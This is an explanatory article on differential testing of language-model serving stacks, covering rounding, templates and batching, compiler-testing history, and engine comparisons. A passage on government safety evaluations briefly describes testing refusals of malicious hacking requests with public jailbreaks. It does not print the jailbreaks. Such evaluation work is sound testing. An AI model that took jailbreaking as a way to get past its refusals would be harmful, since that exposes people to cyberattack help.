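# Differential testing of language-model serving stacks: finding safety-relevant differences between runs of the same weights

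## What a serving stack is and why a safety test depends on one

Differential testing of language-model serving stacks is a way of finding faults in the software and hardware that run language models. A tester gives the same input to two or more systems running the same model, compares the outputs, and treats any difference as a possible bug, much as engineers do with compilers. This is possible because the same model can run on different serving stacks. A released model is mostly a file of weights, the numbers, often many billions of them, that training produced. The serving stack is everything else needed to produce an answer, including a program to load the weights, routines to do the arithmetic, a chip to do it on, and many settings. Anyone who can download the weights can build a stack around them, and two stacks with the same weights often give different answers to the same question.

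Small differences in output between serving stacks usually don't matter, as when two summaries differ by a few words. They matter more in safety testing, which often looks at a single decision, such as whether the model refuses to help with a cyberattack. A tester who sees the model refuse on one stack would like to infer that it will refuse on others, but whether it will depends on what happens between the request and the reply.

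### One request, from text to answer

Suppose a user types "How do I open a lock without the key?" into a chat window. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* explains that a chat model only continues a sequence of tokens, the word-pieces and symbols of a fixed vocabulary. The chat template, a formatting recipe that comes with the model, therefore turns the conversation into one sequence. It joins the messages, often with a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) in front, and adds markers to show who is speaking. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were built from the same base model, but Mistral-7B-Instruct's template puts each user message between a pair of instruction markers, while Zephyr-7B's puts the speaker's role before each message. Many templates also add a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's question instead of answering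 it.

Some tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, automatically add a start-of-text token. Hugging Face warns that if the chat template has already added one, the model receives it twice and may perform worse. Who applies the template also varies. In lm-evaluation-harness, a common evaluation tool, the tester turns it on with a flag, according to *Chat Templates*, part of the tool's manual. Many serving programs apply it automatically when a request arrives as a list of messages.

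The tokeniser then replaces the text with a list of integers, one for each token. Pan and Li (2025), in *A Survey of LLM Inference Systems*, describe this conversion as deterministic, meaning that the same text and the same tokeniser give the same list. If two stacks produce different lists, the difference comes from the template or the tokeniser, both of which are applied before the model's arithmetic begins.

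Now the weights come in. The program looks up a vector, a row of numbers, for each token and carries these vectors through a long series of layers, each with its own weight matrices. In a layer's attention step, the program multiplies the vector xᵢ of the i-th token by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query with the keys of the tokens up to that point and uses the results to mix their values:

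uᵢ = softmax(qᵢᵀKᵀ)V

Here qᵢ is the query, the rows of K and V are the keys and values, and softmax turns any list of scores into positive proportions that sum to one. Adding uᵢ to xᵢ gives the token a vector that reflects its context, so "key" in the lock question can represent the metal object rather than the musical one. A feed-forward step then multiplies this vector by a weight matrix, applies a simple non-linear function such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and multiplies the result by another matrix. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

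Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition, which the serving program hands to kernels, low-level routines that each carry out one calculation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a chip. Two kernels for the same calculation can give different results because computers hold each number in a fixed number of bits, commonly 16 for language models, and round whatever does not fit. In the 16-bit format FP16, the numbers just above 2,048 go up in steps of two, so adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048, and adding another 1 still gives 2,048. Adding the two 1s first and then adding the result to 2,048 gives 2,050. Two correct kernels can therefore return slightly different totals if they add the same numbers in different orders.

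Some operators use quantisation to go below 16 bits, storing a model's numbers or computing with them in fewer bits to save memory or time. Eight billion weights take up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 8 gigabytes at 8 bits. Quantisation deliberately rounds the numbers more coarsely, so a quantised file contains a different set of numbers from the original, although people commonly still call it the same model.

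At the end of the forward pass, the program multiplies the last token's vector by one more weight matrix to get a logit, or score, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The program then picks one token. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest logit. The program can instead draw at random according to the probabilities, usually with a temperature setting that sharpens or flattens them and often with a rule that limits the draw to the most likely tokens. The program can also change the logits before it picks. *Inside vLLM*, Gordic's detailed walk through one widely used serving program, describes a feature that sets the logit of every token outside a required format to minus infinity.

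Testers like greedy decoding because it removes the deliberate randomness, but rounding can still change the output. Suppose that for the lock question the two highest logits are 21.40, for "Sorry", and 21.35, for "First". The gap of 0.05 is the margin, and the smaller it is, the smaller the error that can change the chosen token. In BF16, another common 16-bit format, numbers of this size are spaced 0.125 apart. A program that holds its logits in BF16 rounds both scores to 21.375, so its choice depends on how it breaks ties.

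The program adds the chosen token to the sequence and runs the model again to get the next one. A reply of a few hundred words takes several hundred of these rounds, and the input to each round includes all the tokens chosen so far. A different first word can therefore change the whole answer. For example, the model is most likely to continue with a refusal after "Sorry" but with a set of instructions after "First".

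The program keeps the keys and values of the whole conversation in memory, in the key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them in every round. It fills the cache in a pass over the whole prompt (the prefill phase), then processes one new token at a time (the decode phase). According to Gordic, vLLM stores the cache in blocks of 16 tokens by default and reuses blocks between requests that begin with the same text, such as those that share a system prompt. Whether vLLM recomputes the keys and values for the start of a prompt or reuses cached ones therefore depends on what other users have recently asked.

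Other users' requests can also affect the computation through batching. Generating text for one request at a time is inefficient because the chip must load all the weights to produce a single token. Serving programs therefore process requests in batches, groups that share one forward pass. vLLM joins the sequences in a batch into one long "super sequence" and uses position indices and masks so that each request attends only to its own tokens. It chooses a new batch at every step, adding requests as they arrive. In exact arithmetic, the other requests in the batch would not affect a user's answer, but with rounding, the size of the batch can change the order in which a kernel adds numbers, which can change the last digits of the logits.

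The rounds stop when the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer, when the reply reaches a length limit, or when the reply contains a stop phrase the caller specified. The program turns the tokens back into text for the user.

Naming the serving program does not specify the whole stack, because two operators who both use vLLM may have different kernels, precision and settings. PyTorch's project page *vLLM* lists NVIDIA and AMD GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Intel CPUs among the hardware the program runs on.

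### What a safety evaluation records

In its simplest form, a safety evaluation is a table. In Inspect, a test framework published by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), each row of a dataset has an input (the prompt) and a target (the ideal answer or guidance for grading). According to UK AISI's *Eval Logs*, the log of a finished run contains the task, the model, the generation settings, and the input and output of every sample. A grader, which may be a person or another language model, labels each response, for example as "refused" or "complied". People usually quote the share of prompts whose responses received a particular label.

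CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) applies this procedure to a model whose weights anyone can download. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government's AI testing body, and Z.ai is a Chinese developer. One test consists of 30 requests for help with offensive hacking, each given a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose because many cyber tasks also have legitimate uses. CAISI submitted the requests both unchanged and with a jailbreak, which is text meant to get round refusals. For each model, it used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. Model graders judged which responses were "fully compliant". A separate measure scored how much request-relevant detail each response contained, because a model can agree to help without offering anything useful. With 30 prompts and one response to each, a single flip (a label that changes when only the stack or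 its settings change) would move the compliance rate by 3.3 percentage points.

Some records are much longer. For tasks in which the model works as an agent, writing software exploits over many turns, CAISI counted how many messages the model completed before it began to refuse, up to a maximum of 300. Each message becomes part of the input to the next, so a small early difference can affect many later messages.

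In each of these cases, the label applies to a text that a particular stack produced. CAISI describes much of its stack, though it does not name the serving program. It downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, using three types of NVIDIA processor and the developer's recommended settings. It chose an 8-bit version of the model because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to users. CAISI did not test any hosted service, including Z.ai's, and it warns that evaluations of those services might give different results, "especially for security and safeguards evaluations". Rounding need not cause such differences, since a hosted service can add filters or instructions that are not in the weights.

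CAISI checked its stack by reproducing the developer's published scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on the mathematics contest AIME 2026. It did this to rule out configuration errors and to see whether quantisation had done serious damage. CAISI (2026) had made the same kind of check for another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, using GPQA-Diamond alone. This precaution is sensible and should catch a badly wrong template or a damaged file, but it is much weaker evidence about refusals. A stack could match an average science score and still change whether the model refuses some borderline requests. If the developer's stack and the tester's shared a fault, their scores would still agree.

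### The stacks that users meet

People who use the same model may well run it on a different serving stack from the one used in testing. The download page for *GLM-5.3*, the successor to the model that CAISI tested, has instructions for Transformers (Hugging Face's own library) and vLLM, and a link to hosted providers. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the repository for Kimi K3, a very large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, recommends serving it with vLLM, SGLang or TokenSpeed. Hosting can also limit which tests are run. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) says that the two institutes ran only a selective set of evaluations because of the specifics of the model's hosting setup.

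Operators have good reasons to choose different serving programs. *Bench360* (2025), which compared several by speed, found that LMDeploy suited single requests and frequent restarts, SGLang suited offline batches on mid-range chips, and vLLM performed best with many simultaneous users.

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) give the fullest count of the alternatives in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, which identifies 200 inference engines as of January 2026. They define an engine as standalone software that can load a transformer model (the standard design for language models) and generate text with it. They searched GitHub, the wider web and community forums, and kept open-source projects with at least 100 GitHub stars and commercial services with an active interface. They excluded general libraries such as PyTorch, on which engines are built, and tools for building applications on top of engines.

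| Kind of engine | Number | Who controls the stack |
|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted program | 121 | The user, who can fix program, settings and hardware |
| Managed platform | 51 | The provider, which may change parts of it unseen |
| Router | 28 | Whichever provider the router selects for a request |

Of the 200, 44 had no changes to their main code in six months. Of those 44, 43 were self-hosted, which leaves 78 self-hosted programs under active development. A managed platform may run one of the open-source programs behind its interface, and a router only passes requests on. The 200 therefore provide fewer than 200 independent ways of doing the arithmetic, but still far more than any evaluator will test.

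Readers usually can't work out afterwards which serving stack a researcher used. Pape and colleagues collected more than 35,000 papers from five leading conferences between 2023 and 2025. They used a language model, with manual checks on random subsets, to identify 9,018 papers whose authors had run open-weight models locally. Of these, 2,257 provided no code, and only 36% of that group named the engine in the text. Many of the papers with a GitHub repository did not specify the software environment. Pape and colleagues use the term "deployment gap" for the difference between the stack on which researchers validate a model and the one that serves it in production, and they include safety guarantees among the things that may not carry over.

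When two stacks produce different results for the same request, a tester needs to find out whether one of them has a fault and, separately, whether the difference matters for safety. A program that feeds the model a duplicate start-of-text token has a fault, even if this changes none of the refusals in the test set. Ordinary rounding is not a fault, but if it changes the first word of the reply to a malware request from "Sorry" to "First", it has changed the result of the evaluation, and there may be no bug to fix.

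## How differential testing finds compiler bugs, and what it takes for granted

Compiler testers have long had to tell bugs from permitted differences. A compiler translates a program from a language such as C into instructions for a chip. Many C compilers are meant to follow the same published standard, so a tester can compile one program with several of them, run each compiled version, and compare what they print. This method has uncovered hundreds of bugs, but it works partly because the test programs have properties that a language model's replies lack.

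### McKeeman's procedure

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how engineers at the computer company DIGITAL tested C compilers this way in the 1990s. Their main problem was how much work it took to judge the results. A computer can run millions of random programs, but a person would have to work through each one step by step to know what it should print. Comparing the compilers' outputs avoids most of this work, because a person only needs to look at the few programs on which the compilers differ.

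The engineers first had to generate programs worth running. A compiler rejects most random text at an early stage, so most of its code never runs. McKeeman distinguishes seven levels of test quality:

| Level | What the generator produces | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random characters | One compiler crashed on a line that was too long |
| 2 | Valid C words, separators and spaces | One compiler could not read a hexadecimal number with many leading zeros |
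| 3 | Grammatically correct C | One compiler rejected the valid expression 1==1==1 |
| 4 | Programs that also declare their variables and match their types | Some programs ran, which gave the first interesting comparisons |
| 5 | Programs that also obey every rule a compiler can check in advance | Most programs ran, but many stopped at a division by zero |
| 6 | Programs that also break no rule while running | Differences now pointed to compiler bugs |
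| 7 | Programs built around a partly written model program | Programs printed enough to compare and looked more like real code |

Level 6 matters most for telling compiler bugs from differences the C standard allows. The standard doesn't define the result of some operations, such as shifting a 32-bit number by 40 places, so two correct compilers can give different answers. The generator couldn't avoid all such operations without also excluding some valid programs. The engineers therefore waited until a program produced a difference, then regenerated it with a check around each arithmetic operation and reran it. If a check failed, they discarded the test.

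At level 7, the model program ended with instructions to print the variables. For floating-point numbers, which a computer stores only approximately, the engineers printed only a few significant digits because "differences caused by rounding error were uninteresting to us". If one compiler's program calculated 0.33333331 and another's 0.33333334, both would print 0.333 and the test would pass. Printing fewer digits makes false alarms rare but does not eliminate them, because two very close numbers can still round differently. For example, 0.33349 and 0.33351 would print as 0.333 and 0.334.

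A script sorted the results into folders. One held tests that crashed the compiler under test, and another held tests that sent it into an endless loop. A third held tests in which some of the compiled programs stopped abnormally and others did not, and a fourth held tests in which all the programs finished but printed different things. The script discarded any test that made a comparison compiler crash or loop, since the aim was not to find bugs in those compilers.

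Another script then shortened each saved test. It tried 23 kinds of change, such as removing a statement or replacing a constant with 1, and kept a change only if the problem remained. It repeated the cycle until no change helped. A program of 500 to 600 lines typically shrank to a few lines, often after 10,000 or more compilations. But shortening can turn a valid program into an invalid one, as *Test-Case Reduction for C Compiler Bugs* (Regehr, Chen and colleagues, 2012) points out. The shortened program may still produce a difference, but no longer because of a bug.

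McKeeman also treats command-line flags, configuration files and environment variables as inputs to test. When the engineers first generated flags at random, the first test revealed that a compiler could not compile its own header files.

McKeeman gives no total for the bugs, but reports that the method found new ones every day. Most were in the comparison compilers, so when two compilers disagreed, the engineers knew that something was probably wrong but still had to find out which compiler was at fault. The method was unpopular with developers, who objected that "nobody would do that" when they saw the strange programs that exposed their bugs. McKeeman recommends it mainly for software with few known errors, whose developers have time to deal with new ones.

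### Programs with only one meaning

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a program generator from the University of Utah that avoids most invalid tests because it was designed to give each program a single meaning under the C standard. The standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, for which any result is allowed, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, for which the compiler may choose among several options. For example, adding 1 to the largest signed integer is undefined. Several compilers treated x + 1 as always greater than x, yet also calculated the largest integer plus 1 as the smallest integer, and the standard allows both results even though they contradict each other.

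Csmith tracks what each piece of code may read or change, and drops any piece that would make the result depend on the compiler's choices. It also puts checks around arithmetic that might overflow. Each program prints a checksum, a number calculated from its variables, so the tester has only one value to compare. Csmith avoids the problem of rounding by leaving out floating-point numbers.

The C standard leaves some decisions to the compiler, such as how many bits an ordinary integer has. Yang and colleagues thought it impossible to write realistic programs that never depend on these decisions, so they compared compilers only with others that make the same ones.

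With three or more compilers, the testers could suspect the one whose program printed a different checksum from the majority. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. Developers fixed most of the GCC and LLVM bugs, and gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority. One version of GCC compiled a short function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255 so that it returned true.

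Csmith found errors in CompCert, a C compiler with mathematical proofs of correctness for much of its code, in parts that the proofs did not cover. After CompCert's developers repaired it and extended the proofs, about six processor-years of testing found no case in which the new version produced wrong code. This suggests that the differences Csmith finds in other compilers are mostly real bugs, since a method that often raised false alarms would have raised some here too.

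### Testing one compiler against itself

A tester can also do without a second compiler, as Le, Afshari and Su showed in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs* (2014). They start with a program P and a set of inputs I, and make a second program Q that gives the same output as P for every input in I:

Q(i) = P(i) for every i in I

Two programs that agree on a set of inputs I may behave differently on other inputs. If a compiler translates both correctly, the compiled versions must still agree on I, so any disagreement on I means that the compiler has a bug.

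In *Finding Compiler Bugs by Removing Dead Code*, Regehr describes a test that starts by running a program and recording which lines execute. The tester then deletes some of the lines that did not execute and runs the shortened program on the same input. The output should not change, because the deleted lines did nothing in the first run. But the compiler has to produce code that is correct for every possible input, so the deletion can change how it optimises the rest of the program.

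In one case, Le and colleagues started with a test from GCC's own collection that every compiler they tried handled correctly. One function in it had ten checks, each of which would stop the program if a value was wrong. None was wrong, so the instructions to stop never ran, and their tool, Orion, could safely delete some of them. This made the function small enough for Clang, the C compiler built on LLVM, to copy into the main program as an optimisation. Two later optimisations relied on incompatible assumptions about the same piece of memory, and the compiled program gave a wrong result.

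Le and colleagues filed 195 bug reports on GCC and LLVM in about eleven months. Developers confirmed 147 of them as separate bugs and had fixed 110 by March 2014. Of the confirmed bugs, 95 made the compiler produce wrong code, 33 made it crash and 19 made it very slow. UC Davis's *EMI Project* gives a later total of 1,602 bugs, 1,007 of them fixed.

These figures are a poor basis for ranking the methods. All but four of the 195 reports came from programs that Csmith generated and Orion then altered. Le and colleagues also suggest that most of Csmith's own reports concerned crashes because random programs are hard to aim at a compiler's optimisations. Regehr, who helped create Csmith, disagrees. To avoid duplicates, Regehr's team reported only one wrong-code bug at a time, and developers took longer to fix those bugs than crashes.

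### The oracle problem

All these methods test programs without knowing the right answer. An "oracle" is whatever testers use to decide if an output is right. Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* calls a program "non-testable" if no oracle exists, or if finding the right output is possible in theory but too difficult in practice. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the oracle problem as the challenge of distinguishing correct from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input.

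They also define two ways in which an oracle can fall short. Let G be an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer, and let D be the one that the tester has. D is sound if it accepts only correct behaviour, and complete if it accepts all correct behaviour:

Sound: D(a) ⇒ G(a)

Complete: G(a) ⇒ D(a)

A tester can use agreement between two compilers as an oracle, accepting an output whenever they agree. This oracle is unsound if both compilers can make the same mistake, because the tester will then accept a wrong answer. It is incomplete if both can be right and still differ, because the tester will then investigate a bug that does not exist. Csmith's careful choice of programs deals with incompleteness but not with shared mistakes.

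Another approach is to choose one program as the reference and compare the others with it. This is common at Google, according to *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, a survey of 117 engineers there by Gulzar, Zhu and Han. Engineers typically run a new version of a system alongside an older one that they assume is free of bugs. About 70% of teams used an older version that was already in production or that they had marked as good. This is a practical way to catch unintended changes, but it misses bugs that both versions share and flags correct fixes as differences. The engineers also complained of noisy results that changed from run to run.

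### Independent programs that fail together

Majority voting fails when most of the programs make the same mistake. N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification and a voting system picks the most common output, has the same weakness. If two programs each fail independently on one input in a thousand, both will fail on only one in a million.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this in the 1980s. They asked students at two American universities to write a program that would decide, from simulated radar data, whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They ran the resulting 27 programs on a million further tests and judged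 the results against another program that had already gone through several million tests in an earlier study.

The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and each of the others passed more than 99% of the tests. Knight and Leveson then used the separate failure rates to calculate how often two or more programs should fail on the same test if their failures were independent:

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fail) − P(exactly one fails)

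With their figures, this comes to about 127 tests in a million. The actual number was 1,255, roughly ten times as many. On two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and the programmers who shared them did not all attend the same university. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four others compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference with exact numbers but sometimes gave the wrong answer in borderline cases because of limited precision.

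Rounding differences had already made correct programs look faulty in the earlier study, because the programs performed calculations in different orders. Knight and Leveson therefore gave all the students a function that compared numbers to a limited precision. This prevented many false alarms, but the cosine mistake shows that programmers could still use the function incorrectly.

The experiment concerned one small problem, and Knight and Leveson say that the result may not extend to others. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the work, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of describing it inaccurately. The figure of 1,255 also somewhat overstates the danger for differential testing, because it counts all tests on which several programs were wrong, even if they were wrong in different ways. Each program produced 241 values per test, so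 two faulty programs might well have produced different values, which a comparison would have caught.

Compilers seem less prone to shared errors. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output for a Csmith program. They suggest this is because most bugs occur while a compiler is working on its own internal version of the program, and these versions vary widely between compilers. But Yang and colleagues would have missed any mistake that every compiler made, because the outputs would have matched. Knight and Leveson checked their 27 programs against a separate one, so they could detect a failure common to all 27 unless the separate program shared it.

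### Allowing for rounding

Neural-network libraries do almost nothing but floating-point arithmetic, so their testers could not leave it out as Csmith does. The testing tool CRADLE ran the same trained networks on three libraries, TensorFlow, CNTK and Theano. Pham, Lutellier and colleagues (2019) explain that requiring identical outputs would have flagged practically every network, because Theano and CNTK always gave slightly different values, with gaps from about 0.00001 down to less than a ten-billionth.

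They also found that no single limit on the size of a difference suited every network. A 15-point fall in confidence from 95% to 80% would probably not change a simple image classifier's answer, but one from 60% to 45% might change the move chosen by a network that plays Go. For classifiers, CRADLE therefore scores the correct label by its rank in each library's list of answers. First place scores 16 points, second scores 8, and so on down to 1 for fifth, and lower places score 0. The difference between two libraries' scores measures how much they disagree.

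One photograph of a Petri dish scored the full 16 points. TensorFlow ranked "Petri dish" first, while CNTK ranked "analog clock" first and left "Petri dish" out of its top five. The cause was a misplaced bracket in the code that connected CNTK to Keras, the library the testers used to run all three. The code added a small constant after taking a square root, when it should have added it before. The bug affected 580 of the 5,000 photographs tested with that network.

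The same bug affected a network that identifies dog breeds. On both libraries, it ranked the correct breed first for 29.9% of photographs and in the top five for 64.4%, although its answers for individual photographs differed between them. CAISI's comparison of benchmark scores could miss a bug like this.

CRADLE found 12 bugs and 104 distinct inconsistencies. Another tool, EAGLE, presented at the software engineering conference ICSE, adapts the idea of testing one program against itself. It builds pairs of calculations that should give equal results and runs both on the same library. EAGLE found 20 bugs in TensorFlow and PyTorch.

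More recent tools often use a simple tolerance. FUEL, described by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *May the Feedback Be with You!*, runs a network in a library's ordinary mode and again in a faster, compiled mode. It accepts two numbers a and b as equal if

|a − b| ≤ 0.001 + 0.001 × |b|

FUEL found 104 previously unknown bugs in PyTorch and TensorFlow, and developers had confirmed 93 of them. The tolerance is sensible for finding large errors, but it doesn't guarantee that a language model will choose the same token. For a logit near 21.4, it allows a difference of about 0.022. If the highest logit fell by 0.022 and the second highest rose by 0.022, a margin of 0.04 between them would disappear and the model would pick a different token, even though both logits would pass the test. A fixed tolerance also suits some number formats better than others, so some testers adapt it to the precision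 of the calculation.

### What language models change

When two C compilers disagree, the tester can consult the C standard, but language models have no equivalent. A developer usually releases the weights with a configuration file, a chat template and some instructions, which settle some questions exactly, such as how many start-of-text tokens a prompt should have. These files generally don't specify the order in which a kernel should add numbers, or how many bits it should keep as it adds them. A tester who finds a difference in the last digits of a logit may therefore be unable to determine from them which stack is right.

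Csmith's programs also have only one correct output, while a language model can give many acceptable replies to the same prompt. In exact arithmetic, greedy decoding would produce only one reply, except in a tie, but two stacks that both round in reasonable ways can produce different ones. Discarding such prompts, as McKeeman's engineers discarded invalid programs, would be a mistake in a safety test, because those prompts may be the ones on which a user of another stack gets a different answer.

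Printing fewer digits doesn't solve the problem either. McKeeman's engineers could ignore a small rounding difference because it usually stayed small until the program printed its result. In a language model, it can change the next token and so the rest of the reply. When two logits are nearly equal, a small difference can change which is larger, just as 0.33349 and 0.33351 round to 0.333 and 0.334. In a reply of several hundred tokens, this can happen at any token.

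A tester also can't assume that serving stacks fail independently. They load the same weights, often use the same template, and may share kernels and other components. Regehr observes that cost, one drawback of N-version programming, isn't a problem for C compilers because dozens of independent ones already exist. There are even more inference engines, but several of them may repeat one mistake if they rely on the same code. Three stacks with the same faulty kernel would then outvote a fourth that was correct. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with many versions of a program because language models have made code so cheap to write. But if one model writes parts of two serving stacks, it may well put the same mistake in both.

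## Choosing the stacks and making their inputs identical

Serving stacks that share code can share its bugs, so a tester should find out how much code two stacks have in common before comparing them. The tester also has to make sure that both stacks work from the same input and settings. Hidden differences in these caused most of the largest gap that Pape and colleagues found between stacks.

### Code that several stacks share

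vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, Hugging Face's transformers library, and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM are obvious candidates for a comparison. Different teams maintain them, but they have much in common.

Four of the five stacks use PyTorch for much of their arithmetic. Transformers defines each model once in PyTorch, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. vLLM and SGLang also run on PyTorch, and NVIDIA's *Multi-Head, Multi-Query, and Group-Query Attention* describes a PyTorch version of TensorRT-LLM. The fifth, llama.cpp, is a C and C++ program with its own kernels.

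The attention step usually has special kernels, and how much vLLM and SGLang overlap in the ones they use depends on the chip. FlashAttention is a family of fast attention kernels, and FlashInfer is a library of kernels for serving programs. On NVIDIA's Hopper chips, such as the H100, vLLM tries FlashAttention first and uses version 3, according to vLLM's *Attention Backend Feature Support*. SGLang's *Attention Backend* lists the same version as the default on Hopper for models such as Llama and Qwen. On the newer Blackwell chips, vLLM first tries FlashInfer, which runs TensorRT-LLM kernels there, and SGLang also defaults to TensorRT-LLM kernels. NVIDIA releases these kernels through FlashInfer so that other serving programs can use them. On the older A100, vLLM uses FlashAttention 2 and SGLang uses FlashInfer, so comparing the two gives a more independent check of the attention step on an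 A100 than on either newer chip.

The programs also share the code that describes each model, such as the order of its layers and the formulas inside them. According to the conference slides *transformers write once run everywhere*, developers of other libraries, including vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, typically port the transformers version. Developers who port a formula can easily copy a mistake in it. vLLM can also run the transformers model code directly, according to the vLLM project, in which case there are no separate versions to compare.

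| Shared layer | Who shares it | Example of a fault that a comparison would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Template and settings released with the weights | Potentially all five | The template has a wrong marker before the user's message |
| Model code from transformers | transformers, vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp | A layer uses the wrong constant |
| PyTorch | All except llama.cpp | A PyTorch operation gives wrong results for some sizes of matrix |
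| FlashAttention 3 | vLLM and SGLang on Hopper | The kernel ignores the last few tokens of some long prompts |
| TensorRT-LLM kernels | vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM on Blackwell | The kernel misreads an 8-bit key-value cache |

Two stacks can therefore be independent for some faults but not others. On an H100, vLLM and SGLang each have their own code for grouping requests into batches, so comparing them could expose a batching mistake in either program, but not a mistake in the attention kernel if both use the same one. Even separate code may not be independent, since Knight and Leveson's students made some of the same mistakes without sharing any code.

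To judge independence, a tester needs to know which code actually ran. The program's name is not enough, because vLLM goes down a list of attention kernels and uses the first that supports the current configuration. Its FlashAttention and FlashInfer kernels support 16-bit models but not 32-bit ones. A tester who switches to 32 bits to see if rounding causes a difference will therefore also switch kernels, normally to one written in Triton, a language for writing kernels. Naming the kernel when starting the program is safer, because vLLM then stops with an error if that kernel won't work.

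The same option lets a tester replace one shared layer. According to vLLM (2026), the Triton kernel is always present in vLLM, so a tester with an H100 can run vLLM on Triton and SGLang on FlashAttention 3. Adding llama.cpp also gives a check on PyTorch. None of these comparisons checks the model code, which may have the same origin in all three stacks. The best way to check it is to compare against the developer's original code, if the developer has released it.

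### Transformers as the reference

The transformers library, which Pape and colleagues used as their reference implementation, is a good choice. Hugging Face compares each model it adds with the model's original results, and one of the library's stated principles is that implementations "must be faithful to official results and intended behavior". The code for each model is mostly in one file, so a person can read it. Other projects already treat the library as the standard, and the programme of the PyTorch Conference (2026) describes its model definitions as "de-facto reference implementations".

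The main argument against using transformers as the reference is that, because it is the standard, developers of other stacks may copy its mistakes. If vLLM's developers copied one, a stack that does the calculation correctly will look faulty. Matching the original results should catch large mistakes, but a small one could go unnoticed, especially if it affects only unusual prompts.

Transformers is also slow, because serving speed is not its focus. Pape and colleagues measured it at about 13 tokens a second with Qwen3 Thinking 30B, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, compared with about 152 for SGLang. At those speeds, the longest reply they allowed, 32,768 tokens, would take about 43 minutes on transformers and under four on SGLang. Few operators would use transformers to serve a large model to the public, so a refusal on transformers is only indirect evidence of what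 users will see.

Benchmark scores are not enough to determine which stack is right. Transformers had the best average rank of the six programs, but Pape and colleagues could not show statistically that it was better than any of the others. A higher score can also come from luck. When two tokens have the same logit, PyTorch always picks the one with the lower ID, whereas LMDeploy picks whichever one a parallel routine returns. Making LMDeploy follow PyTorch's rule lowered one model's score on a science test by 3.54 points. Greedy decoding doesn't specify how to break ties, so neither rule is wrong.

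Transformers is still a sensible baseline for comparing the other stacks, as long as the tester does not assume that its outputs are correct.

### Sixteen points between stacks

Pape and colleagues compared transformers with five serving programs: vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy, and Ollama, which is built around llama.cpp. They left out TensorRT-LLM because its dependency versions conflicted with vLLM's. Every test ran on one H100 in the same software container.

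The researchers took more care than most to keep everything else the same. They loaded all the models in FP16, used greedy decoding, and sent one request at a time so that batching could not affect the result. They applied each chat template themselves instead of leaving this to the serving programs, and repeated every test with twelve random seeds.

The five models had between 4 and 30 billion parameters, and two of them were reasoning models. The four benchmarks were GSM8K (1,319 school mathematics problems), GPQA Diamond (198 science questions), SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming tasks). For each model and benchmark, the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores was as follows, in percentage points:

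| Model | GPQA | GSM8K | SimpleQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 4.08 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 3.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.54 | 10.24 | 0.83 | 5.14 |
| Qwen3 30B | 5.30 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 2.57 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 8.59 | 16.60 | 1.00 | 5.71 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 3.45 | 0.38 | 1.37 | 5.71 |

Despite the gaps, the five serving programs ranked the models in the same order as transformers in 19 of 20 cases. The exception was LMDeploy on GPQA, where DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B narrowly beat Qwen3 4B.

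The largest gap, 16.60 points, is equivalent to 219 mathematics problems. It is tempting to read this as the effect of different kernels and rounding, but the individual scores suggest otherwise. Four of the six programs almost agree, and Pape and colleagues found specific causes for the other two:

| Program | Score on GSM8K (%) | Hidden change | Score without that change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
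| transformers | 78.47 | | |
| vLLM | 78.32 | | |
| SGLang | 78.24 | | |
| llama.cpp | 78.24 | | |
| LMDeploy | 73.54 | Extra start-of-text token | 78.24 |
| Ollama | 61.87 | Extra start-of-text token | 69.22 |
| Ollama | 61.87 | Repetition penalty of 1.1 | 73.54 |

LMDeploy and Ollama both put an extra start-of-text token in front of the prompt. Ollama did this even though Pape and colleagues had already applied the template and set Ollama to pass the text on unchanged.

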